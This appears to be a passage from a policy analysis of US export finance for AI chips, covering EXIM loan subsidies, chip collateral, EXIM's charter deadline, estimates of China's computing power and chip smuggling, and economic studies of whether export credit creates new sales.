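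| 10 years | $61m | $48m | $30m | $13m |

A premium of two points removes almost three-quarters of the benefit of a five-year loan. The Arrangement is supposed to have this effect. If agencies charged the same as private lenders for risk, very little subsidy would be left, so the advantage remains only where the public premium is lower than the private one.

The subsidy is therefore larger for buyers whom private lenders distrust. If the private bank wanted 10%, the subsidy on a five-year loan at 6.26% would be worth $38 million, about twice as much as at 8%. If no private bank would lend at any rate, the subsidy can't be calculated this way because there is no private loan to compare with the public one. EXIM would then be making the purchase possible, which could be worth much more to the buyer than a few percentage points of interest.

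### How the US budget counts it

The federal budget might record the same loan as a profit. Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, the government estimates a loan's lifetime cost and records it up front. This cost is the money the government expects to pay out minus the money it expects to get back, including fees and default losses, all discounted at the US Treasury's borrowing rate. The government counts administrative costs separately.

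Suppose the Treasury borrows at 4.25% and EXIM lends the $425 million at 6.26%. If the company repays everything, the government earns about $23 million in today's money. If EXIM expects to lose less than that to default, the loan has a "negative subsidy", meaning the budget records a gain. EXIM expects to send $182.6 million of negative subsidy to the Treasury in the 2027 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service.

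Yet the Malaysian company has received a $19 million benefit. The private bank's 8% rate includes compensation for the risk that losses exceed expectations, while the federal method counts only expected losses. Someone who thinks taxpayers should earn the same compensation as a bank would discount the repayments at 8% and put the loan's cost at $19 million. I doubt the budget figure is complete, since taxpayers do bear that risk, but it determines how much money Congress has to provide.

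A riskier loan needs money from Congress. If EXIM expected to lose 10% of the loan, or $42.5 million, its earnings of $23 million would leave a gap of about $19 million. Congress gave EXIM $20 million for such costs in 2026, so one loan would use up nearly all of it. EXIM has asked for $200 million for 2027, arguing that deals in strategic sectors need larger reserves than it can charge customers for while staying competitive. The 10% is an assumption, and EXIM's reserves across its whole portfolio were 6.4% of exposure in September 2025.

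### Why chips are poor collateral

A lender usually reduces its risk by taking the equipment as security, which it can seize and sell if the borrower stops paying. This works badly for AI chips because they lose value quickly. Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, has 3.4 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H100, released in 2022. If buyers paid only for computing power and a new chip always cost the same, an H100 would be worth 29% of its original price after three years, a fall of about a third each year. A chip shortage can keep the price of old chips up, while high electricity costs can push it down faster.

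The table shows what EXIM could recover if the Malaysian company paid on time and then missed a payment, assuming its cluster loses 30% of its value every year.

| First missed payment | Principal still owed ($m) | Resale value of the cluster ($m) | Shortfall ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | 425 | 350 | 75 |
| End of year 2 | 340 | 245 | 95 |
| End of year 3 | 255 | 172 | 83 |
| End of year 4 | 170 | 120 | 50 |
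| End of year 5 | 85 | 84 | 1 |

The cluster is always worth slightly less than the outstanding debt, even though the buyer paid 15% up front and the loan lasts only five years. With a ten-year loan, the buyer would still owe $212.5 million after five payments, for equipment worth $84 million. The Arrangement should rule out such a loan if chips have a useful life of about five years. But an agency could instead use the useful life of the whole data centre, since the building and its power equipment last much longer. I expect some pressure to do this, because a longer term reduces the annual payments and increases the subsidy.

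Export controls weaken the collateral further. A lender can lease a repossessed airliner to an airline on another continent, and aircraft were EXIM's largest sector in 2025, with 28.1% of its exposure. But a lender that repossesses 10,000 Nvidia chips in Malaysia may need a licence to sell them abroad, and it would have to turn away Chinese buyers, who may be among the most eager. The data centre could also lose income if BIS stopped it from serving certain customers, so the borrower could default just when the chips were hardest to sell.

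Lenders therefore have to rely mostly on the borrower's income. A data centre with a long contract from a reliable customer is a reasonable risk, as is one whose government or parent company guarantees the debt. EXIM's charter requires it to find a "reasonable assurance of repayment" before it lends, and a new operator with no signed customers would struggle to provide it.

### ExportSI and the problem of foreign-made chips

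Before EXIM launched ExportAI (now ExportSI) in May 2026, it could already finance AI exports through its China and Transformational Exports Program. Congress told EXIM to set up this programme in 2019, and it covers ten strategic areas, including AI and semiconductors. EXIM (2025) said it would use the programme to support the American AI Exports Program.

Besides chips and data-centre hardware, ExportSI covers data pipelines and labelling systems, AI models, security technology and AI-enabled software, according to EXIM. Buyers can get insurance and loan guarantees for medium-term deals, and direct loans and guarantees for long-term ones. EXIM offers the same instruments for other exports. The larger change is in how much of a purchase EXIM will finance when some of the goods come from abroad.

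EXIM exists to support American jobs, and it uses the American share of a contract as a rough measure of them. Under its ordinary policy, a contract needs 85% American content to get the full 85% loan, and EXIM finances less if the share is lower. If the $500 million cluster had 60% American content, EXIM would lend about $300 million instead of $425 million. The Malaysian company would have to find $200 million itself instead of $75 million.

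Most AI chips come from Taiwan, so a cluster could easily fall short of the 85% American content normally needed for full EXIM financing, depending on how much of the price EXIM attributes to American design and software. Since December 2020, exports under the China and Transformational Exports Program have needed only 51%. ExportSI loosens the rules further for exports that the Commerce Department has designated, by letting certain foreign content count towards the amount EXIM can finance.

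EXIM gives an example in which this adds more than $80 million in support, or about one-third. That implies an increase from roughly $240 million to $320 million, though EXIM does not describe the deal. At the rates used above, with a one-point premium and a five-year term, an extra $80 million in public loans would save the buyer only about $3.5 million compared with borrowing privately. The extra loan would be worth far more to a buyer who could not borrow the $80 million elsewhere.

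ExportSI also replaces detailed certificates of where the goods come from with simpler statements by the exporter. This should make deals faster, but the exporter has an incentive to overstate the American share, and EXIM will have less paperwork to check the claim against.

Exporters have wanted looser content requirements for years. In an EXIM survey cited by the Congressional Research Service, a majority of exporters and lenders called the requirements the main obstacle to the bank's competitiveness. EXIM's inspector general found that many other OECD agencies have lower thresholds or none. Opponents say looser requirements would mean that American public money supports fewer American jobs, and might encourage companies to build factories abroad. For chips, I think the exporters have the better argument in the short run, because buyers cannot get large numbers of top Nvidia chips without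 TSMC's factories in Taiwan. The opponents' argument gets stronger as American factories become able to make more of these chips.

### How much can EXIM lend?

In September 2025 EXIM had used $34.8 billion of its $135 billion limit, which left about $100 billion, though that figure has probably changed since. In February 2026 EXIM approved a loan of up to $10 billion for Project Vault, a stockpile of critical minerals, and Fitzgerald reports that mining reached 40.3% of EXIM's exposure in the 2026 fiscal year.

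The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* reported that a new law might raise EXIM's limit to $205 billion, but the increase is only a proposal in a Senate bill, S. 4781. The DFC already has a $205 billion limit, which Congress raised from $60 billion in December 2025, so the two agencies are easy to confuse. Neither figure is money set aside for AI.

EXIM is also far from using its full capacity. It approved $8.7 billion of finance in the 2025 fiscal year, equal to about twenty loans of $425 million. One of the few data-centre deals it has announced, a guarantee for Côte d'Ivoire, was worth $66 million. EXIM must notify Congress before its board can approve deals above $100 million, and its inspector general has found vacancies in the division that does technical reviews.

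A single large default could also stop EXIM from lending, because it cannot approve new finance while its default rate is 2% or more. The rate was 1.023% in September 2025, or about $356 million on exposure of $34.8 billion. If the Malaysian company had then defaulted on its entire $425 million, the rate would have risen to about 2.2%. Once EXIM pays out the Project Vault loan, its exposure is larger, so the same default would raise the rate by less. A Senate bill, S. 5254, would raise the limit to 4% and exclude up to $50 billion of strategic lending from the calculation. That would let EXIM take more risks on AI, but it would weaken a limit meant to protect taxpayers from such risks.

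### The charter expires on 31 December

EXIM's charter and the China and Transformational Exports Program both expire on 31 December 2026 unless Congress renews them. According to Fitzgerald, Congress had not renewed the charter as of early December. If it lapses, EXIM can manage its existing loans but cannot approve new ones, so the Malaysian company would need its loan approved by 31 December. The charter lapsed for five months in 2015.

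S. 3772 would extend EXIM's charter by ten years, the longest extension in the bank's history, while a House discussion draft from March would extend it by about five. Other members of Congress would prefer to let the bank close because they think it distorts private lending and gives public money to large companies.

A short extension seems most likely to me. Congress has sometimes extended EXIM through spending bills, and it needs to pass one by 11 December to keep the government open. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) described those negotiations as deadlocked in late November, with some Democrats pushing for a temporary bill that would run into early 2027, when they take control of the Senate. Such a bill could also extend EXIM, but lenders and buyers would have to plan a five-year loan around an agency guaranteed to operate for only a few months.

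Even with a renewed charter, EXIM might be unable to approve large deals. Its board needs three voting members to do so and has exactly three. The term of one of them, Spencer Bachus, expires on 20 January 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. If he left and the Senate had not confirmed a replacement, staff could still approve transactions below $25 million, but a $425 million loan would have to wait. After 120 days without a quorum, a temporary board that includes the secretaries of Commerce and the Treasury would take over. Congress created that arrangement in 2019, after EXIM had spent almost four years unable to approve large long-term deals.

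## Do licence requirements keep chips from the buyers they target?

American chip controls mainly target China. They work if China has less computing power than it would have had without them, and how well they work depends on the size of that gap and how long China needs to close it. Nobody can observe how much computing power China would have had, but researchers have estimated how much it has, which puts rough limits on the controls' effect.

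### How much computing power China has

China can import AI chips legally, smuggle them, make its own or rent capacity abroad. To add these up, researchers convert every chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its top speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an Nvidia H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and the research institute Epoch AI both use this unit. The unit ignores memory, which matters a great deal when a chip runs a trained model.

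According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smugglers had probably brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies about 1.3 million more came from legal imports and Chinese factories. The legal imports included the H20, which Nvidia designed to stay under the American thresholds. Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on H20s for only about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or around $80,000 each, far more than an H100 costs. Part of that price reflects the H20's good memory, but it also suggests how much the controls raised the price of legal computing power.

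ChinaTalk's total is higher because it includes Chinese use of Western cloud services. One of its analysts, Aqib Zakaria, added up shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and cloud access and got about 2.7 million. A colleague then estimated how much computing Chinese AI companies need and got 2.8 million. The second estimate gives the first only limited support, because the colleague already knew Zakaria's figure and admits to a lot of guesswork.

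Rented capacity is the hardest part to estimate. Subtracting Epoch's 2 million from ChinaTalk's 2.7 million leaves about 700,000 H100-equivalents, but this is a crude check because the two counts use different figures for smuggling. Plenty of capacity is available to rent: *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it at about 9 million H100-equivalents. That is what remains of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide between 2022 and 2025 after subtracting sales to China, sales to buyers with no cloud business, and capacity set aside for leading American AI labs.

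| Source of computing power, to the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Indictments, press investigations, dealer sales |
| Smuggled chips (ChinaTalk) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | Projection from a 2024 estimate |
| Legal imports and domestic chips | About 1.3 million | Implied by Epoch AI's total |
| Rented abroad | Perhaps 700,000 | ChinaTalk's total minus Epoch AI's |

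The estimates for 2026 are less complete. Three Chinese internet companies ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that meets the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. If Nvidia delivers the cards, they could be China's largest legal source of AI hardware in 2026.

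Turning these totals into a delay requires a guess at the share of the world's AI chips China would have without controls. China now has about 2 million of 20 million, or 10%. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of new AI chips doubles every nine months worldwide. If China's total grows at about that pace, having half the computing power it would have had without controls puts it nine months behind.

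| Assumed share without controls | Computing power China would have had | Delay, counting chips in China (2 million) | Delay, counting rented capacity too (2.7 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3 million | 5 months | 1 month |
| 20% | 4 million | 9 months | 5 months |
| 30% | 6 million | 14 months | 10 months |

The shares are assumptions, and assuming that China would have bought half the world's chips gives a much longer delay. But across a fairly wide range of guesses, the controls had put China months behind by the end of 2025, and at most a little over a year. Renting recovers about four months of that delay, which helps explain why the Trump administration issued its November 2026 rule on remote access. The same arithmetic suggests that smuggling had recovered about five months, or between two and ten across Epoch's range.

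The table treats all H100-equivalents alike, which probably understates the effect on the most ambitious Chinese developers. A company that wants to train a leading model needs tens of thousands of good chips in one place, and may not be able to gather them through small illegal purchases.

### Smuggling through third countries

Epoch estimated smuggling in two ways. It first added up the cases in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for allegations that might be false and for smuggling that nobody discovered raised this to 530,000. The second estimate started from dealers in China, where selling these chips is legal. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 of them, some with a few dozen chips and one with an order for 2,000. Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by a range of yearly sales and added an allowance for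 chips that never pass through a dealer, which gave 700,000. It then averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on cases.

The estimated total depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch's central guess is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it considers 10% to 80% plausible. Other estimates give similar totals, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk's figure builds on an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, who put smuggling in 2024 at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch's dealer model also draws on their work.

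Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90% of Epoch's known total. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025, although it alleges that most of the rest went there too. The evidence can be firmer in smaller cases, such as Hao Global, which involved fewer than 1,800 H100-equivalents and in which a plea deal supports the claim that the chips reached China.

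Customs records give some independent evidence of smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade figures often differ between countries for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, and some of the servers may have contained no controlled chips. But paperwork errors alone are unlikely to explain a sixfold difference.

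Prices suggest that smugglers haven't met Chinese demand. At the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. If smugglers could move chips freely, the price in China should be close to the price elsewhere plus the cost of smuggling. American licensing is only part of the cause of the rise, though, since Beijing was also restricting H200 imports at the time and Chinese demand was growing quickly.

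### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in November 2026, has become the standard example of failed enforcement, though much of the case against it is still unproven.

According to a timeline from the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. The two departments have announced no charges against Megaspeed, though they say they have charged 17 people in six other chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

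Megaspeed's assets rose about ninetyfold from late 2023 to 2024, to almost $3 billion, according to Singapore corporate records reported by the Associated Press. That is unusual, but a cloud company can grow very quickly during an AI boom without breaking the law.

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but that Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at the company's sites. If the remaining 50,000 all went to China, they would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. They might instead have been in storage, in transit or with lawful buyers, and Epoch's model allows that none reached China. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was no evidence of such exports, and it has since hired an American law firm to count its chips.

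BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, according to the rule as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). BIS did not claim that diversion had happened. Singapore's home affairs ministry investigated Alice Huang in 2025 over server purchases and reported insufficient evidence, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* (2026), although Singapore's prime minister says investigations into the company continue. American newspapers have reported that US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies it, and the US Attorney General said in November that investigators had reached no conclusion.

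BIS listed Megaspeed some 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. Before that listing, the Commerce Department had added nobody to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, asked why it took so long. A criminal investigation can be a reason to wait, since listing a suspect warns it, but by then Megaspeed already knew that agents had visited its offices.

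Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden White House, doubts that listing Megaspeed will have much effect. BIS left out a designation called Footnote 4, which extends an Entity List restriction to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, so the omission should matter only for weaker chips. That seems right, so Megaspeed now faces a presumption of denial for top chips, though the listing does not help recover chips that have already gone.

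### The gap after May 2025

For about a year after May 2025, some sellers seem to have believed that they could openly ship top chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The confusion began when the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. An anonymous paper that circulated in Washington warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened". *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that a supply-chain source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips were shipped this way.

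There was probably no legal gap, because the 2023 licence requirement for companies with Chinese parents did not depend on the diffusion rule. The law firm Covington (2026) told its clients in January 2026 that the administration was still enforcing the requirement. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that the requirement still applied and said it was only clarifying an existing rule. An Nvidia official told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for the company, because Commerce had already told it about the requirement in a letter.

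If the chips required a licence, anyone who shipped them without one broke the law, and BIS had a year to notice. The guidance did not tell data centres to stop using chips they already had. The figure of "hundreds of thousands" of chips comes from one unnamed person, and nobody has published which models they were. If 200,000 of them were Nvidia B200s, each with about 2.3 times the TPP of an H100, they would add up to around 450,000 H100-equivalents, more than two-thirds of Epoch's estimate for all smuggling into China through 2025. Epoch would not have counted them, because they stayed outside China.

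In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Maria Cantwell complained that Alibaba and ByteDance had reportedly trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Some of that could have been lawful renting, since BIS had no clear rule against it before November 2026. The New York Times also reported that a Malaysian data centre called A201 was due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars of Nvidia servers to serve a Chinese technology company, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell' list in June 2025*. The November rule may now stop the project or force its operator to apply for a licence.

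McGuire pointed to another weakness that the May guidance did not address. Chip factories such as TSMC's no longer had to do extra checks on whether the advanced chips they made were for Chinese shell companies. A Chinese designer that gets past a factory's checks does not need to smuggle Nvidia chips. The November rule changed some of the presumptions for chip factories, but it is too new to have shown results.

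### The H200: licensed, shipped and mostly refused

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. BIS turned this into a rule in January 2026. The H200 dates from 2024 and is a generation behind Blackwell, but it is not obsolete. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, found that 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on chips from the H200's generation, Hopper, in December 2025.

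To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth (how fast it moves data to and from memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within these limits, and AMD's MI325X is barely within them. The exporter must also show that the sale will not make American customers wait longer for chips, and must describe the buyer's physical security. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips or a sample of them.

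The testing requirement also lets the US government collect a tariff on the chips. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States for testing before it can send them to China. A proclamation that President Trump signed on 14 January 2026 puts a 25% tariff on them when they arrive. If an H200 costs $30,000, the tariff is $7,500.

The volume cap, half of what American customers receive, was fairly loose because it counted American sales since the chip's launch. For the H200, that meant almost two years of sales.

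Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In January 2026, however, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they would allow H200 imports only in special cases, such as university research. By July, they were offering companies limited permission to buy H200s for training models, probably fewer than 200,000 chips in total, while asking them to run models on Chinese chips. Several large internet companies eventually received about 10,000 H200s each.

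Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 2% of its revenue. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) notes that this figure covers the whole Hopper family and that Nvidia did not report H200 sales separately. At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, which roughly matches the reported deliveries.

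That figure is hard to reconcile with a Reuters report, in which two people said that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. At the same price of $30,000 each, these would be worth $18 billion. Perhaps Nvidia recorded some of those sales in earlier quarters, or middlemen hold chips that no Chinese buyer has paid for, or the count of 600,000 is too high. If the count is right, Beijing was holding back almost as much computing power as Epoch estimates smugglers brought into China through 2025.

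In November Nvidia stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China and gave no reason. By then China had refused most deliveries, according to Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise, quoted from TechCrunch in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). For most of 2026, then, Beijing's import approvals limited China's supply of H200s more than American licences did.

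The controls may still have mattered for better chips. The Institute for Progress estimated that in 2026 the United States would gain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China if it banned all AI chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. If it allowed Nvidia to sell the B30A, a reduced Blackwell chip, the lead would shrink to less than four times. This large difference depends on the ban being watertight and on Beijing letting in the B30A. The H200 gives good reason to doubt that Beijing would.

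### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

The main objection to the controls is that they help the companies they are supposed to hold back. If ByteDance cannot buy Nvidia's best chips, it will buy Huawei's, and Huawei can spend the money on developing better ones. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made this case while lobbying to sell the H200.

Defenders reply that Beijing had decided to replace foreign chips before the controls of October 2022. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. Beijing also turned down most of the H200 chips once it could have them, which seems to support the defenders. But critics can argue that it did so because Chinese officials had learned from three years of controls that Washington could cut off the supply, and no longer wanted to depend on it.

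Both sides may be right about different things. The Chinese government could pay for factories without help from American policy, but it had trouble making private companies buy weaker chips while Nvidia's were available. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers those customers. How much this matters depends on whether a shortage of customers held Huawei back.

Huawei does not seem to be gaining much ground in numbers of chips. It reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The former congressman who wrote in Townhall puts its shipments in China at 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026. If both numbers are right, Huawei's yearly rate grew nearly sixfold in under two years, while the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide grew about fivefold. This comparison somewhat understates Huawei's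 progress, because later Ascends are more powerful than the 910B.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked next to an AI chip's processor, limits Huawei's output. Huawei has been using stockpiled foreign memory, slower substitutes and some smuggled parts. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

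This weakens the objection for the next few years. A company short of memory cannot make more chips just because it has more customers, so refusing to license Nvidia's sales to China adds little to Huawei's output in the short run. The extra revenue could still help China's memory makers expand, and Epoch expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030, so the objection gets stronger towards the end of the decade.

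Huawei's output can be a lot of computing power for China even at 4 per cent of Nvidia's. If Nvidia makes 20 million H100-equivalents in 2026, Huawei could make as many as 800,000, more than Epoch's central estimate of everything smuggled through 2025. Beijing has asked companies to run their models on Chinese chips and keep H200s for training, which suggests that officials consider the Chinese chips good enough for some work.

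China will find it harder to close the gap in chip quality than in quantity. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030, even if Huawei meets its own targets, because it cannot use the most advanced manufacturing processes. This lag is several times longer than the delay in China's total computing power, because Chinese companies also use chips that they imported before the rules tightened, bought from smugglers or rent in other countries.

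## Does government finance create sales that would not have happened anyway?

Refusing a licence or offering a public loan achieves something only if it changes whether the buyer gets the chips. Judging a loan therefore means estimating what the buyer would have done without it, which nobody can observe. But EXIM stopped almost all lending for four years from 2015, and economists have used that period to see which sales disappeared.

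### Two buyers and one loan

In the earlier example of the $500 million cluster, a five-year EXIM loan of $425 million at 6.26% was worth about $19 million to a company that could borrow privately at 8%. If that company would have bought the cluster with a bank loan anyway, EXIM's loan left it about $19 million better off and added nothing to American exports. If another company has the same plans in a country where no private bank will lend for five years, and would buy nothing without EXIM's loan, the whole $500 million is additional.

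Additionality is the share of financed sales that would not have happened without the financing. Suppose EXIM makes ten loans, each supporting a $500 million sale. If four of the buyers would otherwise have bought nothing, additionality is 40%. If each loan costs taxpayers $19 million, the ten loans cost $190 million and add $2 billion of exports, or about 10 cents of subsidy for each extra dollar sold. If only one buyer in ten needed the loan, the cost rises to 38 cents. Many real buyers would have bought a smaller cluster or waited a year without the loan, so their sales are only partly additional.

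EXIM is supposed to screen out buyers who don't need its support. Applicants must show that they could not get private finance (Matray, Müller and colleagues, 2025, *EXIM's Exit*). This is hard to enforce because the applicant knows far more than EXIM about which banks would lend and on what terms.

### What happened when EXIM stopped lending

EXIM's charter lapsed for five months in 2015, and its board had no quorum to approve large deals until 2019. EXIM's support fell by 84% compared with earlier years, although companies kept applying at the same rate. The episode helps economists estimate how EXIM's support affects exports, because a dispute in Congress, rather than weaker demand for American goods, caused the drop.

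Matray and colleagues measured how much EXIM support each product received between 2007 and 2010, relative to its exports. They then checked whether exports of heavily supported products fell after mid-2015 compared with exports of lightly supported ones. To rule out changes in foreign demand, they also looked at nine other rich economies' exports of the same products to the same countries. If Brazil had stopped buying turbines, for example, German turbine sales there would have fallen too.

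One study found that each dollar of lost EXIM support reduced American exports by about $4.49. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly $1.40 to $7.60, but exports of supported products had followed the same path as other exports before 2015 and fell behind only afterwards. Listed companies that had used EXIM lost 12% of their revenue relative to other exporters, and ended up with about 14% less physical capital and 10% fewer workers.

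One dollar of finance could bring in more than four dollars of sales by providing working capital, the money an exporter needs to pay for materials and wages before its customer pays. Exporters typically need 20 to 25 cents of working capital for each dollar of sales, so a dollar of short-term credit can support four or five dollars of exports.

That reasoning doesn't apply to a long-term loan for a data centre. EXIM's $425 million loan supports a $500 million sale, so even if the sale would not have happened without it, each dollar lent adds only $1.18 of exports unless the buyer orders again. Matray and colleagues found similar effects for loans and for insurance, but they warn against treating these as separate results because companies switched between EXIM's programmes.

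Another study of the shutdown, *Does Public Financing Support Increase Exports?*, finds a much smaller loss of 56 cents of exports per dollar of lost support. It uses the synthetic control method, which compares each affected industry with a weighted mix of others chosen to resemble it before the shutdown. If all the lost support had been loans covering 85% of each sale, 56 cents would mean that a little under half of the financed sales were additional. This conversion is rough because EXIM's support included a lot of insurance and short-term credit.

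Agarwal and Wang (2016), in *Does the US EXIM Bank Really Promote US Exports?*, tested whether exports were higher where EXIM had given more support, using data on 226 countries and 94 industries from 2007 to 2013, before the shutdown. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as distance and a shared language. They found no detectable effect overall and kept that conclusion in the 2018 journal version. Outside aerospace, they found a small positive effect. A 10% increase in EXIM support was associated with 0.03% more exports in the same year, or 0.07% once they counted support from earlier years.

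Those percentages are small, but so is EXIM's support relative to total exports. In an industry where EXIM finances 0.5% of exports, 10% more support amounts to 0.05% of exports. A 0.03% increase in exports is then about 60 cents per extra dollar of support, and a 0.07% increase is about $1.40. This estimate is crude because 96% of the combinations of country, industry and year in their data had no EXIM support. By this estimate, their result outside aerospace is closer to those of the shutdown studies than it first appears.

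Agarwal and Wang also cite earlier European work. Egger and Url (2006) found that Austrian export guarantees increased exports by 2.8 times the value of the guarantees, and Moser and colleagues (2008) found a multiplier of about 1.7 for Germany.

| Study | Evidence | Extra exports per dollar (or euro) of support |
|---|---|---|
| Matray and colleagues | EXIM shutdown, compared with other rich exporters | 4.49 |
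| Egger and Url | Austrian guarantees | 2.8 |
| Moser and colleagues | German guarantees | About 1.7 |
| *Does Public Financing Support Increase Exports?* | EXIM shutdown, synthetic control | 0.56 |
| Agarwal and Wang | EXIM support, 2007 to 2013 | None detectable overall |

The shutdown studies deserve the most weight, because EXIM's choice of whom to support can distort the results of other studies. For example, if EXIM lends mainly where exports are already struggling, its loans will look less effective than they are. Even so, estimates from two studies of the same shutdown differ by a factor of eight. It seems safe to say that EXIM created some exports, but not to give a single figure for how many.

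### Airlines that bought Boeing anyway

Averages also don't show which buyers needed the money. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Who Benefits from the Export-Import Bank Aid?*, studied Boeing, which received 35% of EXIM's support and 68% of its loan guarantees before 2014. EXIM guaranteed the finance for about 12% of Boeing's commercial aircraft sales in 2014. They compared airlines that had at least one Boeing aircraft with airlines that had none, to test whether the first group became less likely to order from Boeing after EXIM's board lost its quorum.

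On average, EXIM's guarantees did not create extra Boeing sales. When the guarantees became unavailable, airlines replaced them with private loans, and the chance that private lenders alone financed a Boeing purchase rose by 13 percentage points. But airlines in developing countries became 11 percentage points less likely to choose Boeing, a drop of about 30%, and airlines short of cash cut their demand by 69%. Airlines in rich countries did not change their orders, although they had received roughly half of EXIM's support. Benmelech and Monteiro estimate that Boeing would have had 16% more orders if EXIM had given that half to airlines in poorer countries instead.

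Benmelech and Monteiro think an earlier version of the paper by Matray and colleagues found too large an effect. In that version, EXIM-backed exporters' sales fell by as much as 17%, although EXIM's support was worth only 5% of those sales. Benmelech and Monteiro also question whether companies that sought EXIM's help are comparable to those that did not. Working capital partly explains how the effect could be so large, and Matray and colleagues report that their results barely change when they leave Boeing out.

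The two teams' main findings fit together better than this suggests, because both show that public credit matters when private lenders are reluctant and does little otherwise. Matray and colleagues found that the shutdown's effect was about twice as large for exports to countries with higher risk, weaker courts or less developed banks. Exporters that already had trouble raising money also cut investment the most.

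### From aircraft and machinery to chips

None of these studies focuses on chips. Between 2007 and 2013, electronic components, the category that includes semiconductors, received 0.7% of EXIM's support. That was about $450 million, less than the price of the single cluster in the example. Aerospace received 49%, followed by engines, farm and construction machinery, and tanks.

Private lenders could easily step in when EXIM left because an airliner is excellent collateral. AI chips are much worse collateral, so a bank has more reason to refuse a loan. Benmelech and Monteiro say that withdrawing public credit could matter much more in industries with weaker collateral or shorter product lives. On collateral alone, EXIM's loans should be more likely to create new sales for chips than they were for aircraft.

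The largest chip buyers don't borrow against their chips, though. Microsoft can borrow on the strength of its whole business, and a Gulf state on the strength of its treasury, much as rich-country airlines could. The Next Web suggested in May 2026 that the scheme was aimed at Asia-Pacific and Gulf markets because they had been the most receptive to American AI infrastructure. But a market can be receptive without needing a loan, as Qatar shows.

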